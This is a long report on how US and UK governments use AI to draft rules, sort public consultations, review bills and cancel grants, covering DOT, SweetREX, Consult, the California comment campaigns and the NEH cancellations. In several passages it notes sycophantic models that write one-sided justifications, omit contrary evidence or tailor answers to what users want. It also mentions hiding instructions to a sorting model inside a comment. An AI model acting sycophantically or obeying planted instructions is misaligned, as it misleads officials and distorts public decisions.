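Jones and Ünel, of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, suggest in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that an agency is in a stronger legal position if a model offers three standards, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and officials choose one. Adopting a model's only proposal without further explanation is riskier, because the law requires agencies to consider alternatives. Their advice is sensible, but a model that offers three options can still omit another worth considering.

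Small differences in legal wording can also matter a lot. If a rule requires a valve inspection "once each calendar year" instead of "every 12 months," a company could inspect the valve in January of one year and not again until December of the next, almost two years later. Someone who only proofreads the draft will find nothing wrong with either phrase.

The agency next justifies its choice in the preamble, where it estimates the costs and benefits. A language model can write a fluent case for either interval. If an official has already settled on three years and asks for supporting reasons, a sycophantic model will probably supply them without mentioning a study that supports the other interval. The preamble, which the presenter called "word salad", is one of the most important parts of the document because judges look there for the agency's reasons.

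Finally, the agency has to deal with the comments. If an engineer writes that the valve's seal tends to fail after 18 months, and an AI summarizes her letter as general support for inspections, the agency may never consider the fact that undermines its proposal.

Errors in the legal text are probably the easiest of these to catch, since the text appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and companies' lawyers read it closely. An option the model left out is harder to notice, because nobody will know the agency could have considered the sensors unless a commenter thinks of them.

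### The test of reasoned decision-making

Courts must set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case on what this means involved DOT. In 1981 its road safety agency scrapped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, because manufacturers planned to fit nearly all new cars with automatic belts that people could detach. Two years later, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court rejected the decision, partly because the agency had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags.

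Under the *State Farm* test, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. A rule fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The same test applies when an agency repeals a rule.

Ascher and Lewis, of the legal policy group Governing for Impact, argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the typical mistakes of language models closely match these failings. A model may invent a study, or miss important evidence in a record that is too long for it. They point out that courts already require agencies to explain and defend the mathematical models behind a rule. They think an agency that relies on a language model should have to explain why it chose that model, what prompts it used and how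 it checked the answers.

Courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. If DOT published a rule with a thin explanation and asked Gemini for a better one after a company sued, the court would disregard the new explanation.

The case is harder when officials choose the three-year interval, ask Gemini to write the reasons, and then publish the rule and the reasons together. The reasons are published in time, but they may have played no part in the decision. In 2019 the Supreme Court refused to accept the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that the explanation was "contrived". Ascher and Lewis think an agency risks the same finding if it approves a model's work after a token review. They read the law as requiring officials to do the reasoning themselves, however good the model's text is.

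Jones and Ünel expect less from the courts. They see nothing in the Act that stops an agency from using a computer to gather evidence or even to recommend a policy. If the published rule includes an assessment of the evidence, answers to the important comments and a coherent explanation, a court probably won't ask how the agency wrote it unless something else makes the judge suspicious. They add that agencies already decide much before the comments arrive, and write the final rule mainly to survive a lawsuit.

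Jones and Ünel are probably right about how most cases would go. Judges are reluctant to investigate what officials were thinking, and a well-written preamble gives them little reason to do so. But a challenger who obtained the prompts would have a much stronger case. In the census case, internal documents showed that the department had wanted the question before it looked for a reason. A prompt such as "write a justification for extending the interval to three years" could show the same thing about a pipeline rule. Even Jones and Ünel think that evidence of AI use could sway a judge who already doubts the agency's reasons.

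This could slow down an administration that uses AI to repeal rules faster. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, warned in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that relying too heavily on AI might bring more scrutiny from judges instead of more repeals.

In Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, Goodwin and Salem explain that agencies usually buy AI under the purchasing rules for ordinary commercial products, which give the government little power to demand information about how a company trained its model. They argue that the agency therefore cannot tell whether the model relied on an improper factor, such as a racial stereotype it picked up from online forums. They propose that agencies instead use slower, negotiated contracts that include rights to audit the model.

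Such rights would be useful, but a description of the training data would not explain why Gemini proposed one inspection interval rather than another. Courts also don't ask what an official has read over the years. An agency would learn more from a swap test, which changes one fact in the request at a time and doesn't require the vendor's help.

### The case for AI drafting

Slow rulemaking can also lead to deaths, because a new safety requirement protects nobody until it takes effect. DOT now has fewer people to write such requirements. According to ProPublica, by January 2026, a year into President Trump's second term, the department had lost almost 4,000 of its 57,000 workers, including more than 100 lawyers. If a model can find the relevant studies in an afternoon, an overworked engineer has more time to think about them.

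Ascher criticizes the DOT plan, but in *Some First Principles* he makes a good case for a more limited use of AI. He compares a language model to a junior employee who is diligent and well informed but needs supervision. An agency can use one to review the literature, explain competing views, improve the prose and argue against the agency's own proposal. He also expects the next administration to have a lot to do and few people to do it, so it too will be tempted to use AI.

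Ascher suggests that agencies should not use a model where checking its answer would take as much work as producing it. A lawyer can readily check whether a proposed rule is consistent with one court decision. Checking whether it is consistent with every relevant decision is much harder, because the lawyer would have to find them all herself. Ascher also wants reviewers to see the prompts behind a draft so they can tell whether someone asked for a particular conclusion.

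An agency should generate only as much text as its staff can properly review. This is the weakest part of the DOT plan. If Gemini makes drafting ten times faster but the department has fewer lawyers than before, each draft will get less attention. Zerzan wanted more rules and was prepared to accept lower quality, which is close to the opposite of what Ascher recommends.

Better models will solve some of these problems. They make fewer factual mistakes, and Ascher warns that general beliefs about their quality go out of date quickly. But a better model can also write a more persuasive justification for a decision that officials have already made, and officials may learn less when a model does the writing. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law whom Ascher quotes, says, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." People often discover that an argument doesn't work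 when they try to write it down. An agency could keep that benefit by having its staff write the reasons and asking the model to criticize them.

### SweetREX, the deregulation tool

DOT's plan lets officials decide what they want from Gemini, but the team behind SweetREX, another tool that runs mainly on Gemini, built a preference for deregulation into the process. SweetREX came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, and is named after Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate who was a third-year economics student. In a 2025 presentation, DOGE proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026. It promised to save 93% of the working hours and allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposal, according to Ascher and Lewis.

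The best-documented trial took place at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), whose rules cover areas such as discrimination in mortgage assistance. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes internal documents that the legal group Democracy Forward obtained. The AI tool would analyse every HUD regulation and recommend keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and staff would make the final decision. According to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), the tool's criteria for deleting a rule included whether it imposed costs on private companies and whether it limited business innovation.

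DOGE told HUD's staff they would be in control "every step of the way", but its instructions made elimination "the default case". Employees who disagreed with a deletion had to say so in a spreadsheet and give a reason, while those who agreed apparently didn't have to write anything. Suppose an employee has an afternoon to review 50 proposed deletions and doubts 20 of them. She may only have time to write careful objections to five, and the other 15 would go forward with her apparent approval.

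This is much clearer evidence of steering than the politician test in AlgorithmWatch's study of chatbots, because the desired direction is written in the instructions. The government was entitled to want fewer regulations, but under *State Farm* it still had to consider the case for each one it repealed. A procedure that makes objecting more work than agreeing is a poor way to do that.

The tool also made mistakes. Lambert, in *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*, quotes a Washington Post report in which a HUD employee said that, in a couple of places, the AI had misread the text and wrongly flagged a regulation as going beyond what the law allowed. Mistakes of this kind all favour deletion, and under DOGE's instructions a mistake stood unless an employee noticed it and wrote an objection.

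It is much less clear whether SweetREX changed any rules. Goodwin and Salem write that DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of HUD's regulations and reportedly to write all the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Neither claim shows how many repeals took legal effect. A source who knew the HUD documents told FedScoop that neither they nor the Federal Register would show whether the department had written or rescinded any rule because of the tool. HUD's published inventory of AI uses does not list SweetREX. Ascher and Lewis observed that the expected mass repeals had not happened.

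There was a wider government effort to use AI, though. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* describes a February 2025 guide in which the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing and property agency, told other agencies to use AI to compare their documents with the administration's priorities. Democracy Forward opposes the administration's policies, and its commentary on these records is hostile, but the records came from the government.

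The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) withheld more than 100 documents about how DOGE's team used AI to pick regulations to change or eliminate, according to Harper, who writes about government secrecy for the Freedom of the Press Foundation. HUD claimed that prompts and "deliberative AI input" fall under the exemption for internal policy discussions, which lets officials speak frankly before they make a decision.

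HUD's position has some merit, because an official who tries out a half-formed idea on a chatbot may need the same privacy as one who emails a colleague. But a standing instruction to treat elimination as the default is closer to a policy than to a private thought, so the public has a much stronger claim to see it. Democracy Forward has sued for records on SweetREX and other AI tools. In their January 2026 answer, the Office of Personnel Management (2026), HUD and two other agencies denied every allegation they did not specifically admit.

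People can also ask about an agency's use of AI while a rule is still open for comment. Ascher recommends submitting comments that argue for disclosure, because the agency probably has to give a reasoned reply. Commenting takes little time or money and doesn't depend on winning a records case, but the agency could reply with reasons for refusing.

### Bills drafted with chatbots in Congress

Courts do not require Congress to explain its laws the way an agency must explain its rules, and a bill needs no public comment period. If a chatbot puts a mistake into a bill, the people who read the text before the vote have to find it. In the House of Representatives, the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into legal language, does much of this checking.

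The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that both chambers of Congress have cleared staff to use chatbots for official work, and that some staff draft amendments with them. "Most staff use it," Representative Anna Paulina Luna wrote after an incident involving her own office. Some groups of members have built their own tools. The Republican Study Committee, a group of House conservatives, used one called the Byrd Bot to help prepare a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). The bot generates provisions meant to comply with the Byrd Rule, which limits what a budget bill can contain if it is to pass the Senate with a simple majority.

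AI-drafted bills can make more work for House lawyers. *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico report based on interviews with eight current and former officials who have worked in or with the office. One person who had advised the office on AI said that its lawyers spend more time repairing AI-drafted legislation than they would need to write it from scratch. This is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because it is one anonymous person's estimate with no measured times.

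But repairs could take longer. A lawyer who starts from nothing asks the member what the bill should do. With a finished draft, she has to work out which parts the member wanted and which parts the chatbot supplied. If a bill on rural hospitals includes a definition that excludes half of them, the member may have chosen it to save money or may never have noticed it.

The office was under strain well before chatbots became routine. In Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, its head gave these figures for the first 60 days of two successive Congresses, which began in January 2023 and January 2025:

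| First 60 days | 118th Congress | 119th Congress | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for legislation | 3,271 | 5,623 | 72% |
| Bills introduced | 1,259 | 1,744 | 39% |

It would be wrong to blame AI for most of this rise. The number of bills introduced had already been growing, from 6,536 in the 114th Congress to 10,564 in the 118th, and a 60-day surge may not continue for the full two-year Congress. Burke's 2025 testimony mentioned AI only as something the office was trying to understand better. By March 2026, according to Stan, the office was telling Congress that it was preparing for the extra work.

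The office has also hired quickly, growing from 47 lawyers in 2018 to 73 in April 2025, which lowered their average experience from 15.5 years to 12.1. Burke said the office teaches congressional staff to understand legislation mainly by drafting it with them, and that its workload already left too little time for this. Staff who arrive with a finished text from a chatbot may miss that teaching altogether.

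Few public tests have measured how well AI does this kind of work. The Congressional Research Service, which gives Congress nonpartisan analysis, has tried using AI to reduce a backlog of bill summaries. Its director told a House committee in June 2026 that less than 3% of the results met the service's standards, FedScoop (2026) reported. She asked for $1.6 million a year to hire AI specialists and obtain a confidential, specialised model that would give more accurate results. The figure reflects one office's tools and demanding standards, and the best models available in late 2026 might do considerably better. It still suggests that a summary that satisfies a busy staff member can fall well short of what a specialist would accept.

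In 2025 Burke announced a "formatting only" service for people who already have a draft, under which his office puts the text into the proper form without any legal review. This was a reasonable way to save the lawyers' time for those who want their advice, but a bill that a chatbot wrote can come out looking as professional as one that an experienced lawyer drafted. Most bills never become law, so a bad one often does no harm. A bad amendment to a bill that Congress is almost certain to pass is more dangerous. Members filed more than 1,387 amendments to the 2025 defence authorisation bill after it left committee, and the House adopted 338.

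## AI in public consultations in Britain and California

Governments often ask the public for written comments before changing a policy. Officials now use AI to sort these comments, and campaigners use it to produce them. Both uses can change what decision-makers believe the public wants.

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some of them draw more than 100,000 responses. Reading the responses can take officials months, so departments often pay private companies to do it. The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Redbox, has developed a tool called Consult to make the work faster and cheaper.

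### How Consult sorts responses

Consult starts by listing themes for each question. According to DSIT's *Consult*, the tool's public record from May 2025, a language model (GPT-4o at the time) reads the responses in batches and lists the topics in each batch. It then merges similar topics and rewords them in neutral terms. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the list might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

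Officials who work on the policy check this list against example responses. They can merge, split, rename, add or delete themes. Once they approve the list, the model goes through all the responses again and tags each one with the themes it contains. Officials can then open a response and change its tags. A dashboard shows how often each theme came up.

Without AI, officials usually build the list of themes from a sample of responses, so they may leave out a point that nobody in the sample made. Consult has an advantage here because it builds the list from every response.

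### How F1 measures accuracy

Researchers test such a tool by comparing its tags with those of human reviewers. They usually report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two kinds of accuracy.

Suppose that 100 responses raise the theme of cost. The tool tags 90 responses with "cost", and 72 of those tags are right. *Precision* is the share of the tool's tags that are right, so it is 72/90, or 0.80. *Recall* is the share of the relevant responses that the tool found, which is 72/100, or 0.72. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

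F1 = 2 × (0.80 × 0.72) / (0.80 + 0.72) ≈ 0.76

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a tool can't get a good score by tagging everything. If it tagged all of 1,000 responses with "cost", its recall would be perfect, but its precision would be 0.10 and its F1 only about 0.18.

Consult's evaluators calculate F1 for each response and average the scores. If a reviewer ticks "cost" and "safety" and the tool ticks only "cost", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and the response scores about 0.67.

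### Tests of Consult

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test of Consult on a live consultation. The Scottish Government had received about 2,000 responses on how to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six expert reviewers checked Consult's tags and left them unchanged for 60% of responses. The average F1 score was 0.76, and reviewers took a median of 23 seconds to check a response.

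Consult handled a much larger consultation for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. At the Scottish reviewers' typical pace, they could have checked roughly 3,400 responses in that time, so they probably checked only a small share of the total.

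The largest published test concerned the reform of disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers 87,738 answers and 125 reviewers. The F1 scores from the three consultations were:

| Consultation | Consult compared with reviewers | Reviewers compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water regulation | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
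| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |

The water test has two scores for Consult because there were two groups of reviewers. The government also announced that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. That comparison overstates Consult's advantage, because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

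The disability scores have a different weakness, because reviewers saw the boxes Consult had ticked and changed the ones they thought were wrong. Two people who separately correct the same draft often end up closer to the draft than to each other, even if the draft isn't very good. People also tend to stick to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring.

Britain's Department for Transport has tested a similar tool, which uses Google's Gemini models, in both ways. Its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives an F1 of 0.75 when people had tagged the responses without seeing the tool's answers, and 0.93 when they had started from its answers and corrected them. The two tests used different questions, so anchoring may not explain the whole gap. But 0.75 is probably the better guide to how closely such a tool would agree with someone working independently.

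Consult's scores on responses from an organised campaign on disability benefits also varied widely between rounds. In the first round, it scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two sets of reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In a later round with one reviewer per response, it scored 0.86. The Incubator for AI found these results encouraging, but it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from better tagging and how much from the way the test worked.

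An earlier and smaller test compared Consult and two policy advisers with a senior adviser, whose answers counted as correct. The tool matched her themes 62% of the time, and the two advisers matched them 70% to 73% of the time. The advisers made procedural errors in 29 of 1,200 responses, such as skipping one or putting a label in the wrong place, and the tool made none. The two advisers agreed with each other only 62% of the time, and there is often no single correct way to tag a response. A newer model than GPT-4o might well do better.

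### Minorities that a good score can hide

An average can't show whose responses a tool gets wrong. In the example of the 100 responses about cost, suppose 80 are in standard English and 20 are in slang or broken English. The tool finds 72 of the 80 and none of the 20. Its recall is 0.90 for the first group and zero for the second, but its overall F1 is still about 0.76. If the 20 are mostly from recent immigrants, officials might never learn that the policy is too expensive for them.

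The Department for Transport says language is the main way its own tool could disadvantage a group. It found no systematic difference in accuracy between the demographic groups it could observe. Consult's average F1 on the disability consultation was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for people who did not. This is good evidence against a large bias by disability, but weaker evidence about how wording affects accuracy, because disabled people don't all write in the same way.

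Consult tends to miss points more often than it invents them. In the disability test, reviewers added a theme 19,047 times and removed one 6,498 times.

The Scottish test suggests that Consult can miss unusual points. Both Consult and the reviewers could mark a response as "Other" if its reason was not on the list of themes. The reviewers did this 793 times and Consult 47 times. About a third of the times reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". Some of these changes were reviewers' mistakes, but in others the person had given a reason and Consult had recorded none.

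Makinson and colleagues argue that such errors hardly matter for policy, because the ranking of the themes stayed nearly the same. On average, themes moved by about one place or less, although a few moved by four or five. In their example question, however, the top two themes changed places, so a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have got a different answer from Consult than from the reviewers. Consult counted 318 responses for one theme and 277 for the other, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329.

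### The officials who approve the themes

Whoever approves the list of themes can change their ranking without changing any responses. Suppose a consultation on a housing scheme draws 700 responses that welcome the new homes, 500 that object to traffic and 300 that object to flooding, and no response mentions both traffic and flooding. New homes rank first, but if an official merges traffic and flooding into "local impacts", that theme ranks first with 800.

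Either list could be reasonable. The Scottish reviewers split a theme about all protected characteristics, such as age and disability, into a separate theme for each one. They knew which decisions the government had to make and wanted themes that would help. But an official who knows what the minister hopes to hear can change the themes too, just as officials could when they did all the sorting by hand.

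The Scottish reviewers later thought they had changed too much. When they went back to responses they had marked "Other", they often found that an early, longer list from Consult had covered the point. Publishing the long list next to the final one would let outsiders see what was left out.

People are still needed at this stage because the tools miss themes too. When the transport ministry tested its tool without human help, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found. The ministry also has the tool list rare themes separately, because a theme raised by only a few people could still be important.

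In the water review, policy experts individually read the long submissions from companies, regulators and environmental groups, while AI helped to sort the open-text questionnaire answers (Independent Water Commission, 2025). This probably focused the experts' time on the most detailed responses, but it also meant that sorting errors fell mostly on ordinary members of the public. In its record, DSIT acknowledged unresolved legal concerns about whether officials would properly read and consider every response.

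The government credited Consult with speeding up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. There is no evidence that different tags would have led to a different decision.

### Software that judges whether a comment supports a rule

Some US agencies that sort comments with AI also use it to judge whether each one supports the proposed rule. Consult has also sorted responses into agreement and disagreement before looking for topics. Its sorting matched the senior adviser's judgement about 85% of the time, a rate comparable to that of the human advisers.

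Many comments are neither simply for nor against a proposal. A shop owner might write that she wants cleaner air but needs more time to replace her boiler. A doctor might oppose a pollution limit because he wants a stricter one. If the software counts both as opponents, officials may wrongly conclude that the public wants no rule.

Errors like these can reverse the apparent majority. Suppose 5,500 people support a rule and 4,500 oppose it, and the software classifies every opponent correctly but counts 15% of the supporters as opponents because they express reservations. It would report 5,325 against and 4,675 in favour, despite classifying nearly 92% of the comments correctly.

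A US agency does not have to follow the majority, since its legal duty is to answer the significant points. But a headline figure can affect how much political risk officials think they are taking, and elected board members may pay more attention to it than lawyers do.

### The CiviClick emails in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules to encourage a switch from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. Manufacturers would have had sales targets for electric heaters and would have paid a fee for each gas heater they sold. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

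The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation from February 2026, traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

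Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, has taken credit for the campaign. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer questions about who had paid for the emails, and his connection to the firm does not prove that the gas company paid for them.

Critics call the campaign *astroturfing*, which means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. Organised comments are not dishonest in themselves. Of the 50,114 responses to the British water review, 48,345 came through four campaigns, but the commission knew which groups had run them and reported the numbers. In California, the concern is that people's names may have appeared on emails they had never seen.

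The agency's staff noticed that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written. They also noticed that several messages came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people.

Staff contacted 172 of the people named on the emails to check whether the emails were authentic. In *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* (March 2026), Takemura reported that only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it.

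Five replies are far too few to show how many of the 20,000 emails were fake. Even if the five were a random sample, finding three fakes among them would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were probably not random, because people who learned that a stranger had used their name had more reason to reply than people who remembered sending the email.

The role of AI is also uncertain. Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, denies that the company used AI in this campaign but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. He said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. The agency examined the emails' language patterns and metadata, the technical information attached to a message. It found the emails suspicious but did not firmly conclude that AI had written them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your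 Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

Whether people consented to a letter sent in their name matters more than whether AI wrote it. A resident may ask a chatbot to write a letter and agree with every word, and a company could forge letters without AI.

The environmental group Sierra Club, which had supported the rules, announced in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) that 22 state and local officials had asked the attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate. According to Takemura, no formal investigation had begun by mid-March 2026.

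### Why the effect on the vote is unproven

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick had "made the ultimate difference". He and the company had a commercial reason to claim that the campaign changed the vote.

The emails plausibly mattered, because the vote was close. If two members had changed sides, the rules would have passed 7–5. But the members also faced other pressure. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. The top federal prosecutor in the area had threatened to challenge the rules in court, and a federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of the opponents worried about the cost of new appliances and home upgrades.

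To find out what the emails changed, an investigator would need to know how members had planned to vote before the emails arrived. Private notes or messages might show this. Without such records, nobody can separate the effect of the emails from the effects of the lawsuit threat and the mayors' letters.

A similar campaign took place around San Francisco. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company sent at least 85 letters about a rule on gas water heaters. The company uses AI and had been paid by the Bay Area Council, a business-backed group. Ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent such comments. The regulator's staff later recommended delaying the rule by a year.

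Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council did not answer questions about what the money was for, so there is no proof that it was spent on letters. There were far fewer letters than in Southern California, which may have made each one look more like a real neighbour's opinion.

### When AI writes the comments and AI sorts them

A campaign once had to either send thousands of copies of one form letter, which officials could easily recognise and group together, or get fewer, more varied letters by persuading people to write their own. A language model can produce thousands of letters that make the same argument in different words.

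A tool like Consult would do nothing to stop this, because it tags letters by topic whether or not a real person sent them. Suppose 2,000 people answer a consultation, and 900 of them mention health while 600 mention cost. A campaign then adds 1,000 AI-written letters about cost. Even if the tool tagged every response correctly, cost would now lead health by 1,600 mentions to 900.

The campaign might also have an advantage because AI prose is usually fluent and direct, so the sorting tool may tag its letters more reliably than a rambling letter from a real resident. Consult's code is public, so researchers can look for faults, but a campaign can also test letters until the tool tags them as the campaign wants. A dishonest sender could also hide an instruction to the model in a comment.

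If officials read only the dashboard and a few examples, no one may notice that one company's letters outweigh the responses of hundreds of people in the ranking of themes the minister sees. This could happen even if every official followed the correct procedure. None of the known cases shows this happening from start to finish, because there is no evidence that the California regulators used AI to sort the emails.

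AI also helps people who would otherwise stay silent. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature, notes that AI has made participation easier by helping individuals draft comments. Someone who struggles to write in English may now be able to explain how a rule would affect her. Software that detects and deletes AI-written text would therefore be a poor defence, even if it worked reliably.

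### Possible defences

California's lawmakers have tried to define who counts as a member of the public. Both chambers passed the California Legislature's *SB 1159* (2026) with no votes against, and the governor approved it on 30 September 2026. As introduced, the bill specified that terms such as "person" and "member of the public" in the laws on public meetings, records and rulemaking do not include AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026).

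This makes it easier for an agency to disregard a comment from an AI agent that acts on its own. It is less useful against emails like the ones in Los Angeles, which carried people's names, because the agency would still have to find out whether those people had agreed.

**Confirming the sender** when a comment arrives would probably work better than writing to people afterwards. A website could email each sender a confirmation link and count the comment only after someone clicks the link. The South Coast agency is considering a secure portal and a check that each sender is human. Asking for a postcode is easier but weaker, because a campaign with a database of addresses can fill in the postcodes.

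Every extra step also puts off some real people. Kelly Hickler, a planner, told Planning Magazine that online comments have opened the process to carers, shift workers and people with disabilities. She worries that demands for personal data will discourage them. People who attend in person aren't a representative sample either. Planetizen's *What the tsunami of votes against data centers can teach planners* cites a study of 115 California cities, which found that speakers at public hearings tend to be older, whiter, more male and more likely to own their homes.

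**Reporting campaigns separately** keeps them from swamping other responses. The water commission received responses from four campaigns and separately reported the two whose questions or letters did not match its own questionnaire. It merged matching answers from the other two into its main results and noted where they had greatly increased the numbers. Separate reporting works if a campaign identifies itself. To find one that doesn't, an agency can look for shared sending addresses, bursts of similar arguments and identical errors. It could also require companies that submit comments in bulk to name their client and keep proof of consent.

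Checking the sorting tool requires people who have not seen its answers. An agency could have staff tag a random sample of responses from scratch, plus extra responses from groups whose wording the tool might misread. Staff should also check responses that the tool marked as giving no reason. This takes more work than correcting the tool's tags, but it could take much less than reading every response.

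Agencies can also give less weight to the number of responses they receive. The Department for Transport advises its staff to describe a view as "dominant" rather than give an exact percentage, because people choose whether to respond. If an agency wants to know how many residents support a rule, it can survey a random sample, and a campaign can't add 20,000 people to that sample. The agency can then use written comments to find arguments and facts it has missed, which a single good letter can provide.

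## AI that helps decide who gets public money

Governments hand out money through grants, contracts and benefits, and AI can help decide who receives it. The best-documented case comes from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds books, archives, museums and research. In April 2025, staff of DOGE, the cost-cutting team behind SweetREX, cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. They used ChatGPT to help choose and justify the cancellations. Scholars' and writers' organisations sued, which made the emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony public.

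Before 2025, outside experts assessed each application to NEH, staff made a recommendation, an advisory council gave its view, and the head of the agency decided. Cancellations were very rare. An official with about two decades at the agency could remember only "a couple", according to the judge's ruling in the case, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026).

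### One prompt for 1,162 grants

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), a loose term for efforts to include groups that have faced discrimination. NEH staff rated the connection of each grant awarded since January 2021 to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or "N/A" (not applicable).

Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over the review in March. Neither had worked in government or assessed humanities projects before. Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel, so he gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of the 1,162 grants that staff had marked N/A. His prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told ChatGPT to answer factually in under 120 characters, with a yes or no followed by a brief explanation. The full prompt appears in the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’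 Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026).

Fox did not define DEI, and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither man read the grant applications. The words "at all" made the test very broad, because almost any project about people has some connection with culture or identity. If Fox had asked whether promoting DEI was a project's main purpose, ChatGPT would probably have flagged far fewer projects.

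The required format was also a problem because it put the "Yes" before the explanation. Unless the version Fox used worked through the question first, ChatGPT could only justify an answer it had already given. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might also have inferred from the repeated requests that the two men wanted reasons to cancel grants. That would be sycophancy, which is plausible, but only a comparison with a more neutral prompt could show it.

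ChatGPT linked these projects, among others, to DEI:

| Project | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|
| Digitising Boston Pops concert broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the period |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It helps people understand Roman history and law |
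| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | It highlights the industry's influence on officials |

ChatGPT's answer about plastics exceeded the prompt's 120-character limit and contained the phrase "this description", which the prompt had banned. Anyone who read it would have seen that something was wrong. But according to McMahon, the government could not name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason.

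Other answers matched what Fox was looking for. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, because the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox testified that he agreed, since the film focused on "a singular race". A better model might not have flagged the Boston tapes, but it would probably still have flagged this film, because Fox counted any project about a particular minority as DEI.

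### Objections inside the agency

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in a spreadsheet that labelled 1,057 grants as DEI. Beside each grant was either ChatGPT's explanation or a note that NEH had identified the connection to DEI. DOGE therefore had a reason, however poor, on file for every label, but it did not share those reasons with the recipients. They got form letters saying that their grants no longer served the agency's priorities.

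Michael McDonald, the agency's acting head, did not know that ChatGPT had written any of the explanations. On 1 April he told Fox in an email that the projects his staff had marked N/A were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". He asked DOGE to spare any grant whose stated reason showed no connection to DEI, but acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Fox then sent the letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

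As with SweetREX, the procedure favoured cancellation. DOGE would cancel every N/A grant unless McDonald and a colleague chose to keep it, and they could not keep any grant labelled DEI. Fox told McDonald that he was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the remark was a tactic to speed things up and that the White House had not applied any pressure.

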